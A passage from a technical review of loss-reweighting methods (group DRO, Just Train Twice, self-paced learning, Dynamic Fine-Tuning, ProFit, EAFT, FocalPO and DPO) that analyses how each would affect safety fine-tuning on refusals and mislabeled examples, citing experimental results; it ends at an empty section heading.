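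Group DRO is less sensitive to mislabeled examples than focal loss or mining, because one wrong label barely changes the average loss of a group of thousands. A wrong label still matters in a group of 56. A group that is mostly mislabeled, or that the model lacks the capacity to fit, is a bigger problem because its loss stays high and its weight keeps growing.

Adjusting each group's weight during training can work better than fixing it in advance. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO, which adjusts the weights, with fixed weights that made every group count equally. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 64% with ordinary training, 88% with equal group weights and 91% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 66%, 65% and 78%. Equal weighting failed there because the groups were not equally difficult, and the model fitted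 the rare group at the expense of the others.

A safety team could define its groups by type of harm, but it would still have to multiply each group's loss by some measure of severity.

### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is expensive and requires the team to know in advance which groups matter. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the model's own mistakes instead. It trains a first model for a limited time, collects the training examples that model misclassifies, and trains a second model on the full dataset with those examples repeated several times. The first model's training must stop early, because with enough training the model would fit every example and leave no mistakes to collect.

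They tested the method on Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and blond men are rare. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and models tend to misjudge harmless ones that mention, say, Muslims or gay people. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets. CVaR training, described in the first section, trains only on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss.

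| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) | 67.9 (82.4) | 57.4 (92.6) |
| CVaR training | 75.9 (96.0) | 64.4 (82.5) | 68.0 (82.0) | 60.5 (92.5) |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 72.6 (78.6) | 69.3 (91.1) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) | 69.9 (88.9) |

Just Train Twice improved accuracy on the worst group in all four datasets but lowered average accuracy each time. In CelebA, blond men are about 0.9% of the data, so among 1,000 images the method would make about 3 fewer mistakes on blond men and about 79 more on everyone else. That trade is worthwhile only if a mistake on the rare group does at least 26 times as much harm as a mistake on anyone else. Some safety failures easily meet that condition, but mistakes about hair color probably don't.

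The method works by finding kinds of cases that the model handles badly. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19% of the first model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues then replaced every misclassified image with a random one from the same group, and the second model's worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The individual mistakes were hardly more useful than other images of the same kind. If the same is true of safety data, a prompt that draws harmful answers is useful mainly because it shows that the training set needs more prompts like it. The team could then write new ones with reliable labels instead of repeating the original, whose label is in doubt.

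Keeping the list of mistakes fixed for longer also helped. When Liu and colleagues updated the list every 10 passes over the data, accuracy on the worst group was 77%, compared with 89% when they updated it every 50. They suggest that CVaR training does poorly for a related reason. Its selection changes at every step, and at some points it included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. Scores go out of date as a model learns, but constant rescoring can keep shifting training toward whichever cases are worst at the moment.

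Just Train Twice still needs group labels on a small validation set, which the team uses to choose settings such as the number of repetitions. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both are below the figures for ordinary training in the table, so a team that reweights its failures and then picks the model with the best average score can lose the whole benefit. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 labeled images was enough.

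### Why the weights can stop mattering

Sagawa and colleagues first ran group DRO with the usual settings and trained until the networks fitted all the training data. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training.

Example weights matter when a model can't fit all its training examples, because they determine which mistakes add the most to the loss. A network large enough to fit every example doesn't have to trade one mistake for another. Once its loss on every example is close to zero, the weighted total is also close to zero, whatever the weights.

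In classification the loss never reaches zero, and further training keeps widening the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the alternatives. At a large margin m, the loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives w × e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − ln w)). A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin, since ln 256 ≈ 5.5. That change matters much less at a margin of 500 than at a margin of 5.

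Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, measured how the effect of weighting fades during training. They trained a network to tell 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 pictures of dogs, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, that number had no clear relationship to the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test picture, about the same as the 78% agreement among models with the same weights and different random starting points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't change the pattern, because the network could memorize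 the wrong labels too.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a version of this for a broad class of methods, including those that change the weights during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss. Each training step changes the parameters by some combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one setting of the parameters that training can reach this way fits every example, so training ends there even if the weights change the path it takes. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, and show that linear classifiers also end up with the same boundary whatever the weights. The proofs assume that training continues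 for a very long time and that every weight settles at a value above zero, so they don't cover removing examples.

L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, keeps the margins from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored some of the effect of weighting examples, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The penalty has to be strong. Zhai and colleagues show that if a regularized network still gets its training loss below ε, its outputs can differ from those of ordinary training by only about √ε. The team therefore has to accept a visibly worse fit to the training data if the weighting is to matter.

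Stopping early works for a similar reason. Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group under three conditions:

| | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ordinary | CelebA: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Stopping early and regularizing strongly both made ordinary training worse for the rare group. A network that cannot fit every example will get some wrong, and without extra weight on the rare ones, those are the ones it misses. So a team that uses either remedy with equal weights may do more damage to rare cases than if it had trained for longer. Average accuracy would hardly reveal the damage. On Waterbirds, ordinary training still averaged 93.8% when accuracy on the weakest group had fallen to 6.7%.

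### Larger models and rare groups

Reweighting might become less effective as models grow, because larger models can memorize more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by training networks of increasing width on CelebA, with weights that made every group count equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the examples in its worst group, while the largest misclassified more than 60% despite having a lower average error.

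Their explanation is that training favors the solution that requires the network to memorize less. A network that relies on the shortcut only has to memorize the rare exceptions to it, while one that relies on the real feature has to memorize every example for which that feature is unclear. In a large dataset, there can be many more unclear examples than exceptions. In a simulation with groups of equal size, the shortcut lost this advantage and larger models did better on the worst group.

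Sagawa and colleagues tried removing examples from the large groups instead of giving the small ones more weight. They cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on the remaining data had an error of 11.1% on average and 15.1% on the worst group. The best reweighted small network did slightly worse on average and much worse on the worst group. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples had a lasting effect and reweighting them did not. Over long training, changing which cases are in the training set can therefore matter much more than changing their weights.

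Another remedy is to change the margins, which Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) do in *Importance Tempering* by multiplying the model's output inside the loss by a factor for each group. A factor of 0.1 makes the model separate that group's examples with ten times the margin, and this requirement doesn't fade when the model fits all its data. On a set of small images in which half the classes had a hundredth as many examples as the others, accuracy rose from 21.5% to 57.2% on the worst class and from 67.5% to 76.7% on average. Lu and colleagues also report that their method raised worst-group accuracy in larger models, and conclude that size doesn't force a model to rely on shortcuts. The two findings are compatible if the problem comes from combining large models with ordinary weights.

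Lasting emphasis on a rare group can also make a model less accurate overall. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) prove for a linear model that wider margins for the rare group lower the worst-group error but raise the average error. In their simulation, with 10 rare examples out of 200, too much emphasis eventually gave the common group the highest error.

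### How much of this applies to one pass over the data

Most of these experiments trained for tens or hundreds of passes, whereas teams often fine-tune language models for one pass or a few. In the most relevant experiment, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. After a single pass, the weights should therefore still have most of their effect.

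A perfect fit is also harder to reach when a model generates text than when it chooses between two labels. A prompt has many acceptable answers, so the loss on a response the model hasn't seen before stays well above zero, and the model still has to trade some cases off against others. The proofs by Zhai and colleagues assume this trade-off has disappeared.

The weights may still have an effect, but a harmful one. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and stopped early, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, but in a similar comparison, giving every group equal weight lowered it slightly. In a short run, training ends before the harm from badly chosen weights can fade. For example, a mislabeled refusal with a weight of 20 pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction once, and there is no later pass in which the rest of the data could correct the error.

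Some safety training may resemble long training more than a single pass over the data would suggest, because its examples repeat. A list with 500 variants of one role-play template gives the model nearly the same example 500 times. Developers also run several rounds of training on overlapping prompts, and the model may fit the short, standard wording of a refusal almost perfectly within the first few hundred examples. Weighting later copies more heavily would then do very little, because their gradients would already be close to zero. This is an inference from the image and BERT experiments, but a team can easily test it by training two copies of the model with different example weights. If both copies have near-zero training loss on the heavily weighted kind of prompt and fail equally often on new prompts of that kind, the weights have probably stopped mattering, and adding new kinds of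 prompts is likely to help more than raising the weight on the old ones.

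## Giving less weight to the cases a model gets wrong

Boosting, hard-example mining and focal loss work well when a large loss usually means the model has something to learn. When a large loss more often means the label is wrong, a team may do better to give high-loss cases less weight. Older methods drop or down-weight whole examples. Methods from 2025 and 2026 do the same to individual tokens, partly to stop fine-tuning from damaging skills the model already has.

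### Self-paced learning

In *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) wanted a better way to train models with hidden variables. Suppose a photograph is labeled "car" but the car's location isn't marked. The model has to guess the location while it is still learning what cars look like, and bad early guesses can lead to a poor solution that further training doesn't improve. Kumar and colleagues expected that starting with easy examples would avoid this.

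Their method chooses the model's parameters w together with a selection variable v for each example, which is 1 if the example is in use and 0 if it isn't. It minimizes

r(w) + the sum over all examples of v × (L − λ),

where r(w) is a penalty on large parameters, L is the example's loss and λ is a threshold. Using an example changes the total by L − λ, so it lowers the total only if the loss is below λ. Training alternates between the two sets of variables:

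1. Hold the model fixed and select every example whose loss is below λ.
2. Hold the selection fixed and train the model on the selected examples.
3. When neither step helps any more, raise λ and start again.

In their experiments, the first threshold admitted more than half of the examples, and each later one was 30% higher. Training stopped only after every example was in use. The final rounds are therefore ordinary training on the full dataset, and the early selection affects only the model those rounds start from.

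The gains were uneven. One test was to predict whether DNA sequences bind to a given protein. For four of the five proteins, the error rate changed by less than a percentage point. For the fifth, where the standard method sometimes got stuck, the error rate fell from 35.4% to 30.8%.

In the batch of 1,000 examples from the previous section, the losses of the four groups are 0.01, 0.36, 1.61 and 4.61. A threshold of 1 drops the ten hardest examples. If their losses stayed the same and the threshold rose by 30% a round, nine of them would return after two rounds and the last one after six.

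### The hidden robust loss

Self-paced learning also worked well on data with many errors, and *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* (Meng, Zhao and Jiang, 2015) explained why. For a fixed threshold λ, an example with loss L adds L − λ to the total if it is used and 0 if it is not. Under the best selection, each example adds the smaller of these, which equals min(L, λ) − λ. Since λ is constant, the method minimizes the sum of min(L, λ), which is the ordinary loss capped at λ.

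Meng and colleagues proved that the alternating steps never increase this capped total. Each training step minimizes a simpler function that is never below the capped total and equals it at the current parameters, so lowering the simpler function cannot raise the total. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) proves that the steps also converge under weak conditions. *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows that the equivalence holds for the objective itself, whatever procedure minimizes it.

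Statisticians call this kind of loss robust. With the cap at 1, an example adds the same amount whether its uncapped loss is 4.6 or 46. Small changes to the model don't change that amount, so the example has no effect on training. A mislabeled example usually has a high loss once the model has learned from similar cases with correct labels. The mislabeled example that came to supply 61% of the push under focal loss would supply none here.

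The cap gives limited protection against wrong labels. If 500 role-play prompts share the same wrong label, the model may learn it, and the loss on those prompts then falls below the cap. The cap also applies equally to wrong labels and to correct labels to which the model assigns a low probability.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at a similar rule from reinforcement learning. Imagine that a model samples responses to a prompt and gets a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. A demonstration with probability 0.01 would come up about once in 100 samples. If each success then counted 100 times as much, the average update would be the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. In symbols, where y* is the demonstration and π(y) is the probability the model gives a response y,

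−∇ log π(y*) = the average over sampled y of (1/π(y)) × reward(y) × (−∇ log π(y)).

Wu and colleagues blame the factor 1/π for unstable training and overfitting, because it grows without limit as the demonstration becomes less likely. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss, −log p, by the model's probability p for that token. It weights individual tokens because the probabilities of whole responses are too small to be useful weights. DFT treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p.

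The equation is correct, but it doesn't show that 1/π is a mistake. That factor makes the model learn demonstrations it would rarely produce itself, so canceling it changes the goal of training. The gradient of DFT's loss is the same as the gradient of 1 − p, which can never exceed 1. DFT therefore has a cap too, although a smooth one, and 1 − p is almost the same for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.000001.

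Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked math problems and averaged each model's accuracy over five math tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialized in math, scored 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after DFT. DFT also did better than ordinary fine-tuning for the other four models, and it did better on average in tests of programming and of math problems with pictures.

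Other researchers found smaller gains or none. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the same small model on problems from the same collection, and DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of about 3 points on six math tests. Other comparisons started from models already trained to follow instructions, as a safety team often does. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained three such models on math, and DFT scored 4 to 11 points below ordinary fine-tuning.

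### ProFit

*ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops unlikely tokens altogether, training at each step only on those to which the current model gives a probability above a threshold τ. This is self-paced learning applied to tokens, with the loss threshold fixed at −log τ, or about 2.3 for τ = 0.1.

The argument for giving low-probability tokens less weight is that they are mostly matters of wording. Liu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro sort the tokens of reference answers into those essential to the reasoning and those that other words could replace. Most low-probability tokens were replaceable. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples with their method, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 52.3% on five tests of math, science and following instructions, compared with 50.3% for DFT and 41.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 27.0% with their method, 22.4% with DFT and 26.7% with ordinary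 fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues warn that the assumption about wording holds mainly for tasks that depend on logic.

The next table gives each group's share of the total push in the batch of 1,000 examples. With cross-entropy, the ten hardest examples together accounted for 18.5%.

| Examples | p | Self-paced learning, λ = 1 | ProFit, τ = 0.1 | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.99 | 25% | 21% | 30% |
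| 90 | 0.7 | 75% | 62% | 65% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 17% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.03% |

The assumption about wording fails for many refusals. In the earlier example of a 60-token refusal, the first token has a probability of 0.05 and each of the others has 0.99. The first token largely decides whether the model refuses. It receives 62% of the push under cross-entropy but 7.5% under DFT. ProFit with a threshold of 0.1 masks it and trains only on the other 59 tokens, which the model already predicts well.

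### Entropy and confident conflicts

A target token can have a low probability because the model is uncertain or because it gives another token a high probability. *Entropy* distinguishes the two cases. It is the average of −log p over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is high when many tokens are about equally likely and near zero when one token has nearly all the probability. Diao and colleagues call a target token a "confident conflict" if both its probability and the entropy are low.

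They suspected that these conflicts cause much of the damage fine-tuning does to a model's other skills, because the model has to change a great deal to fit them. In a first experiment, they ignored tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and nearly all of the damage disappeared. Their method, EAFT, is less drastic. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, divided by log 20 so that the weight lies between 0 and 1.

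In the refusal above, suppose the model gives the remaining 0.95 probability to a single alternative such as "Sure". The entropy weight on the refusal's first token is then 0.07. If the model instead spreads the 0.95 evenly over 19 other openings, the weight is 1. DFT would give the token a weight of 0.05 in both cases.

EAFT did limit the damage. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 19,000 math answers written by a larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its math score from 68.3% to 69.4%, and EAFT raised it to 69.3%. Its average score on three general tests fell from 81.1% to 76.5% with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 80.1% with EAFT. The results were similar for training on medical questions and on calling software tools, though the model learned slightly less about the tools with EAFT.

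Some confident conflicts are worth learning from. When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the math score fell to 65.6%, below the model's starting score.

### When a bad habit looks like a wrong label

A rule that weights training examples using only the model's loss and entropy cannot always distinguish a mislabeled example from a correct one that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model responds to a role-play prompt with usable instructions for making a poison 99% of the time, and the team adds a correct refusal to the training set. The set also contains a harmless chemistry question that someone mistakenly paired with a refusal, and the model rightly answers that question 99% of the time. If the first token of each refusal has a probability of 0.01 and a single alternative has the rest, the loss on that token is 4.6 and the entropy is 0.06 in both cases.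 The rule must give both examples the same weight, so if it stops the mislabeled refusal from spoiling a good answer, it also stops the correct refusal from fixing a dangerous one.

Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT is unsuitable for training meant to override what a model has learned, such as correcting outdated facts, and that it can preserve errors the model makes with high confidence. Safety training sometimes has to correct such errors.

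How much this matters depends on how often a prompt draws a harmful response. Most of the failures Gupta and colleagues found in Llama were infrequent. If a prompt draws a harmful response once in 64 attempts, and the first token determines whether the response is safe or harmful, the safe opening has a probability of about 0.98. DFT then weakens the push toward it by less than 2%. If the prompt draws a harmful response 60 times in 64, the safe opening has a probability of about 0.06 and DFT weakens the push by 94%. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, DFT therefore weakens the correction most on the prompts where the model is least safe.

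Preserving what a model already does confidently could also help safety. In Gupta and colleagues' control run, fine-tuning Llama on harmless prompts alone raised its rate of harmful responses. If confident conflicts in the harmless data caused some of that rise, EAFT might prevent part of it. DFT is less promising because Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) found in *PriFT* that it moved a model further from its starting point than ordinary fine-tuning did.

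### Evidence from facts and rare cases

Learning facts is a reasonable stand-in for this part of safety training, because the model has to produce an answer it would not have given before. Wu and colleagues tested DFT on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They conclude that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions, and warn that it may not suit hard examples or subjects that are scarce in the training data. Liu and colleagues saw a milder decline with ProFit, whose accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell as they raised the threshold, probably because the names of uncommon things often have low probabilities.

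Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning an older Llama model on 10,000 medical exam questions, using only half of the answer tokens at a time. Training on the half to which the model assigned higher probability lowered its average accuracy on three medical tests from 31.4% to 27.3%. With the less probable half, accuracy was 33.8%, slightly better than the 33.4% from using all the tokens. On math, Liu and colleagues had found that training only on low-probability tokens did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Low-probability tokens seem to be mostly wording in a worked math solution, while in a medical answer they often contain the new information, and safety data has both kinds.

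Wang and colleagues also tracked how DFT changes the probabilities of individual tokens in held-out medical answers. They sorted the tokens into five groups by the probability the model gave them before fine-tuning. During training, the probabilities of tokens in the top groups quickly rose to almost one, and those in the lowest groups fell toward zero. A token that starts with a high probability gets a large weight, so training raises its probability, which increases its weight further. Unlikely tokens get little weight, so training on other tokens can push their probabilities down further. Ordinary fine-tuning had the same effect, but it was weaker.

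Giving less weight to the cases a model gets wrong can raise its average score while leaving more cases that it never gets right. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem on five math tests. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over the tests.

| | Correct answers | Problems with no correct answer in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.0% | 35.9% |
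| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5% | 44.5% |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 35.9% | 46.1% |

The difference between the last two rows in the right-hand column is small, and it was reversed for another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where DFT left 42.6% of the problems without a correct answer and ordinary fine-tuning left 45.0%. If safety prompts followed the Qwen2.5 pattern, the overall failure rate would fall, but the number of prompts on which the model almost always fails would rise slightly.

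Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) starts from the fact that many datasets contain a large number of rare subgroups, some with only one example each. A model can't infer the right answer for such a subgroup from the rest of the data, so it has to memorize the example. It also can't tell whether a lone example is a mistake or belongs to a real subgroup. Feldman proves that when there are enough rare subgroups, the most accurate learner memorizes these examples anyway, even though this causes some errors. If 1,000 lone examples each represent one in 10,000 future cases, a model that ignores them all may get as many as 10% of future cases wrong. This argument counts every error equally, so it understates the harm of ignoring rare subgroups if some of them are dangerous requests.

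The other result concerns a method that protects the privacy of training data by limiting how far any one example can move the model. The method scales down, or clips, every gradient above a fixed size and then adds random noise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2019) found that this lowered accuracy most for groups with few examples. A classifier of gender in photographs, for example, lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. A model tends to have larger gradients on the groups it handles badly, so clipping removes more of their influence. The noise also lowers accuracy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. But clipping only reduces an example's influence, and a loss cap can remove it entirely.

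The main experiments behind DFT, ProFit, EAFT and PriFT tested math, programming, medicine, tool use and general knowledge rather than safety. Nobody appears to have measured rare harmful responses in models trained with any of these rules. A basic test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on the same refusals, with and without a rule's weighting, and compare them on new prompts of the kinds the original model failed most often.

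### Keeping the failures that matter

In self-paced learning as Kumar and colleagues designed it, the threshold rises until every example is included. Fan, He and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Paced Learning*, compared rising and fixed thresholds on a synthetic problem of filling in a matrix from noisy entries. A low fixed threshold discarded hard but valid entries as if they were errors, and the rising threshold outperformed every fixed one they tried. But a rising threshold eventually lets the wrong labels back in too. A team can stop before then, but it would leave out any correct examples whose losses were still above the threshold.

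DFT has no threshold to raise, although a token's weight grows with its probability. The growth can be very slow. In a simple model with two possible answers, where only one example affects the outcome and each step is small, raising the right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as many steps with DFT as with cross-entropy.

To reduce the polarization, Wang and colleagues propose computing the weights from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this reduced the share of problems with no correct answer in 16 attempts from 46.1% to 31.4% and raised average accuracy. Using the frozen copy breaks the feedback loop but makes the initial discount permanent. A correct refusal that starts at a probability of 0.01 keeps a weight of 0.01 throughout training, so in the two-answer model it would take 100 times as many steps to learn as with cross-entropy.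 Wang and colleagues also offer a version that keeps a token only if that token and all equally or less likely tokens together have at least half of the total probability. This rule keeps a refusal's first token when 20 openings are equally likely, but masks it when "Sure" has a probability of 0.95.

Entropy tests also protect examples the model is unsure about, but they don't show whether a confident model is right. In *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) disagree with Diao and colleagues about confident conflicts, arguing that a mistake made with low entropy is often a critical failure and deserves more emphasis. Their method ranks the possible tokens by probability and compares the target's rank with the rank expected from the model. When "Sure" has a probability of 0.95, their formula gives the first token of the refusal a weight of 1.26, while EAFT gives it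 0.07. Both papers report good results on math, so math accuracy can't settle which rule is safer.

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* shows how an entropy rule can fail. It describes a method that fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way, then rescales each part of the learned change to make the model's predictions more certain. In a simplified case with two answers, this strengthens the helpful parts of the change when the right answer is already ahead, but strengthens the harmful parts when the wrong answer is ahead.

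A team therefore needs information from outside the model to tell a bad habit from a wrong label. The simplest approach is to have people check the labels on high-stakes cases, give those cases their full cross-entropy weight, and apply DFT or a similar rule to the rest. If the last example in the batch of 1,000 were a checked refusal, this exemption would raise its share of the push from 0.03% under DFT to 3.3%. That is more than its 2.2% share under cross-entropy, because DFT still weakens the push from the other examples. Jiang, Meng and colleagues describe a more flexible option in *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*, which combines the model's losses with what the team knows before training, such as which examples should come first. Either way, a wrong label that the checkers miss has its full effect, and a kind of harm that nobody listed as high-stakes gets no exemption.

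## Learning from preference pairs the model ranks wrongly

In preference training, each case is a pair of responses, and the model fails when it favors the one people rejected. DPO gives such pairs extra weight by default. Several groups have tried to reduce this weight or drop the hardest pairs, while others have tried to train almost entirely on hard pairs.

### The weight DPO gives a pair

DPO assumes that the chance of people preferring one response to another is σ(the difference between the two rewards). It takes a response's reward to be β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the margin is therefore

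m = β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))],

where π is the current model's probability, π₀ is the frozen starting model's, and β is a constant that limits how far training moves the model. The model's implied probability that the preferred response is better is p = σ(m). As noted earlier, the slope of the loss, −log p, with respect to m has size 1 − p, so a training step moves the parameters in the direction

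β × (1 − p) × [∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)].

The bracketed term makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and 1 − p is its weight. A pair with p = 0.1 gets nine times the weight of a pair with p = 0.9.

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every pair has m = 0, p = 0.5 and a weight of 0.5, even if the model is a million times more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. DPO therefore gives extra weight to pairs that training has so far moved in the wrong direction, which may not be the pairs the model was most wrong about at the start.

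### Why wrong rankings seldom flip

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the emphasis corrects wrong rankings. They counted a pair as correctly ranked if the model was at least as likely to write the preferred response as the rejected one. Unlike p, this measure does not depend on the frozen copy. Most of the preference-trained models they examined ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets.

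They then trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, and tracked how a 2.8-billion-parameter model ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, the model ranked correctly fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

A theorem in the paper explains why. If the starting model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one by c, the ranking flips only when m reaches βc, which requires p to reach σ(βc). Over 100 tokens, an average difference of 0.2 per token gives c = 20. With β = 0.1, p then has to reach 0.88, by which point the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. With c = 50, p has to reach 0.993, and the weight falls below 0.007. The pairs with the worst starting rankings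 lose almost all their weight before the ranking changes.

A wrong ranking doesn't prove that the model behaves badly. It may rank one particular refusal below one particular harmful answer and almost never write either of them, and longer responses tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Late in training, they found, it kept rising while the model's win rate fell. (The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's responses to another model's.)

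A growing margin doesn't prove that the model behaves well, either. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so both responses can become less likely while the loss falls. If training lowers the log-probability of a refusal by 5 and that of a harmful answer by 15, the margin at β = 0.1 rises from 0 to 1, although the refusal becomes about 150 times less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may also be harmful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this likelihood displacement and associates it with pairs of very similar responses.

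### FocalPO

If DPO rarely corrects the pairs it emphasizes, giving them less weight may cost little. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, multiply the DPO loss by p^γ, which makes it −p^γ log p. Focal loss uses the factor (1 − p)^γ and has the opposite purpose. They set γ to 0.05 and trained two models, with these results:

| | Llama-3 8B: DPO | FocalPO | Mistral 7B: DPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
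| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 47.5% | 49.8% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 48.2% | 54.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 33.1% | 34.6% | 16.4% | 17.1% |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general instructions and Arena-Hard has 500 difficult ones. GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers on both. The length adjustment corrects for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers.

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite emphasis by multiplying the loss by (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1. This did worse than DPO, and they conclude that training should concentrate on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

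The formulas support a weaker conclusion. The size of FocalPO's update, leaving out β and the bracket as before, is

p^γ × (1 − p) × (1 + γ ln p).

| p | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Emphasis on wrong pairs, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.019 |

FocalPO's update is largest near p = 0.1, where the model ranks the pair wrongly by a clear margin. The paper places the peak near a margin of zero (p = 0.5), but the update doesn't shrink to its size at that point until p falls to about 0.001. FocalPO therefore still favors wrongly ranked pairs, though less than DPO does, and it gives correctly ranked pairs almost the same weight as DPO.

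The comparison also tested the two kinds of emphasis at very different strengths. Under DPO, a pair at p = 0.1 gets 9 times the update of a pair at 0.9. FocalPO lowers that ratio to about 7, while the opposite version raises it to about 52, mostly by cutting the updates on correctly ranked pairs to a fifth or less of their size under DPO. The experiment shows that such a large cut is harmful, but it doesn't show whether a milder version that raised the ratio from 9 to 11 would do better or worse than DPO.

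FocalPO's gain of 6.5 points on the length-adjusted Llama test is surprisingly large, given how close its weights are to DPO's. Every pair starts at p = 0.5, where FocalPO's update is only 7% smaller than DPO's. For Mistral, β was 0.01, so a pair would reach p = 0.1 only if training shifted its log-probability ratio by about 220 in the wrong direction. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied across repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the gain was luck.

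### Dropping the hardest pairs

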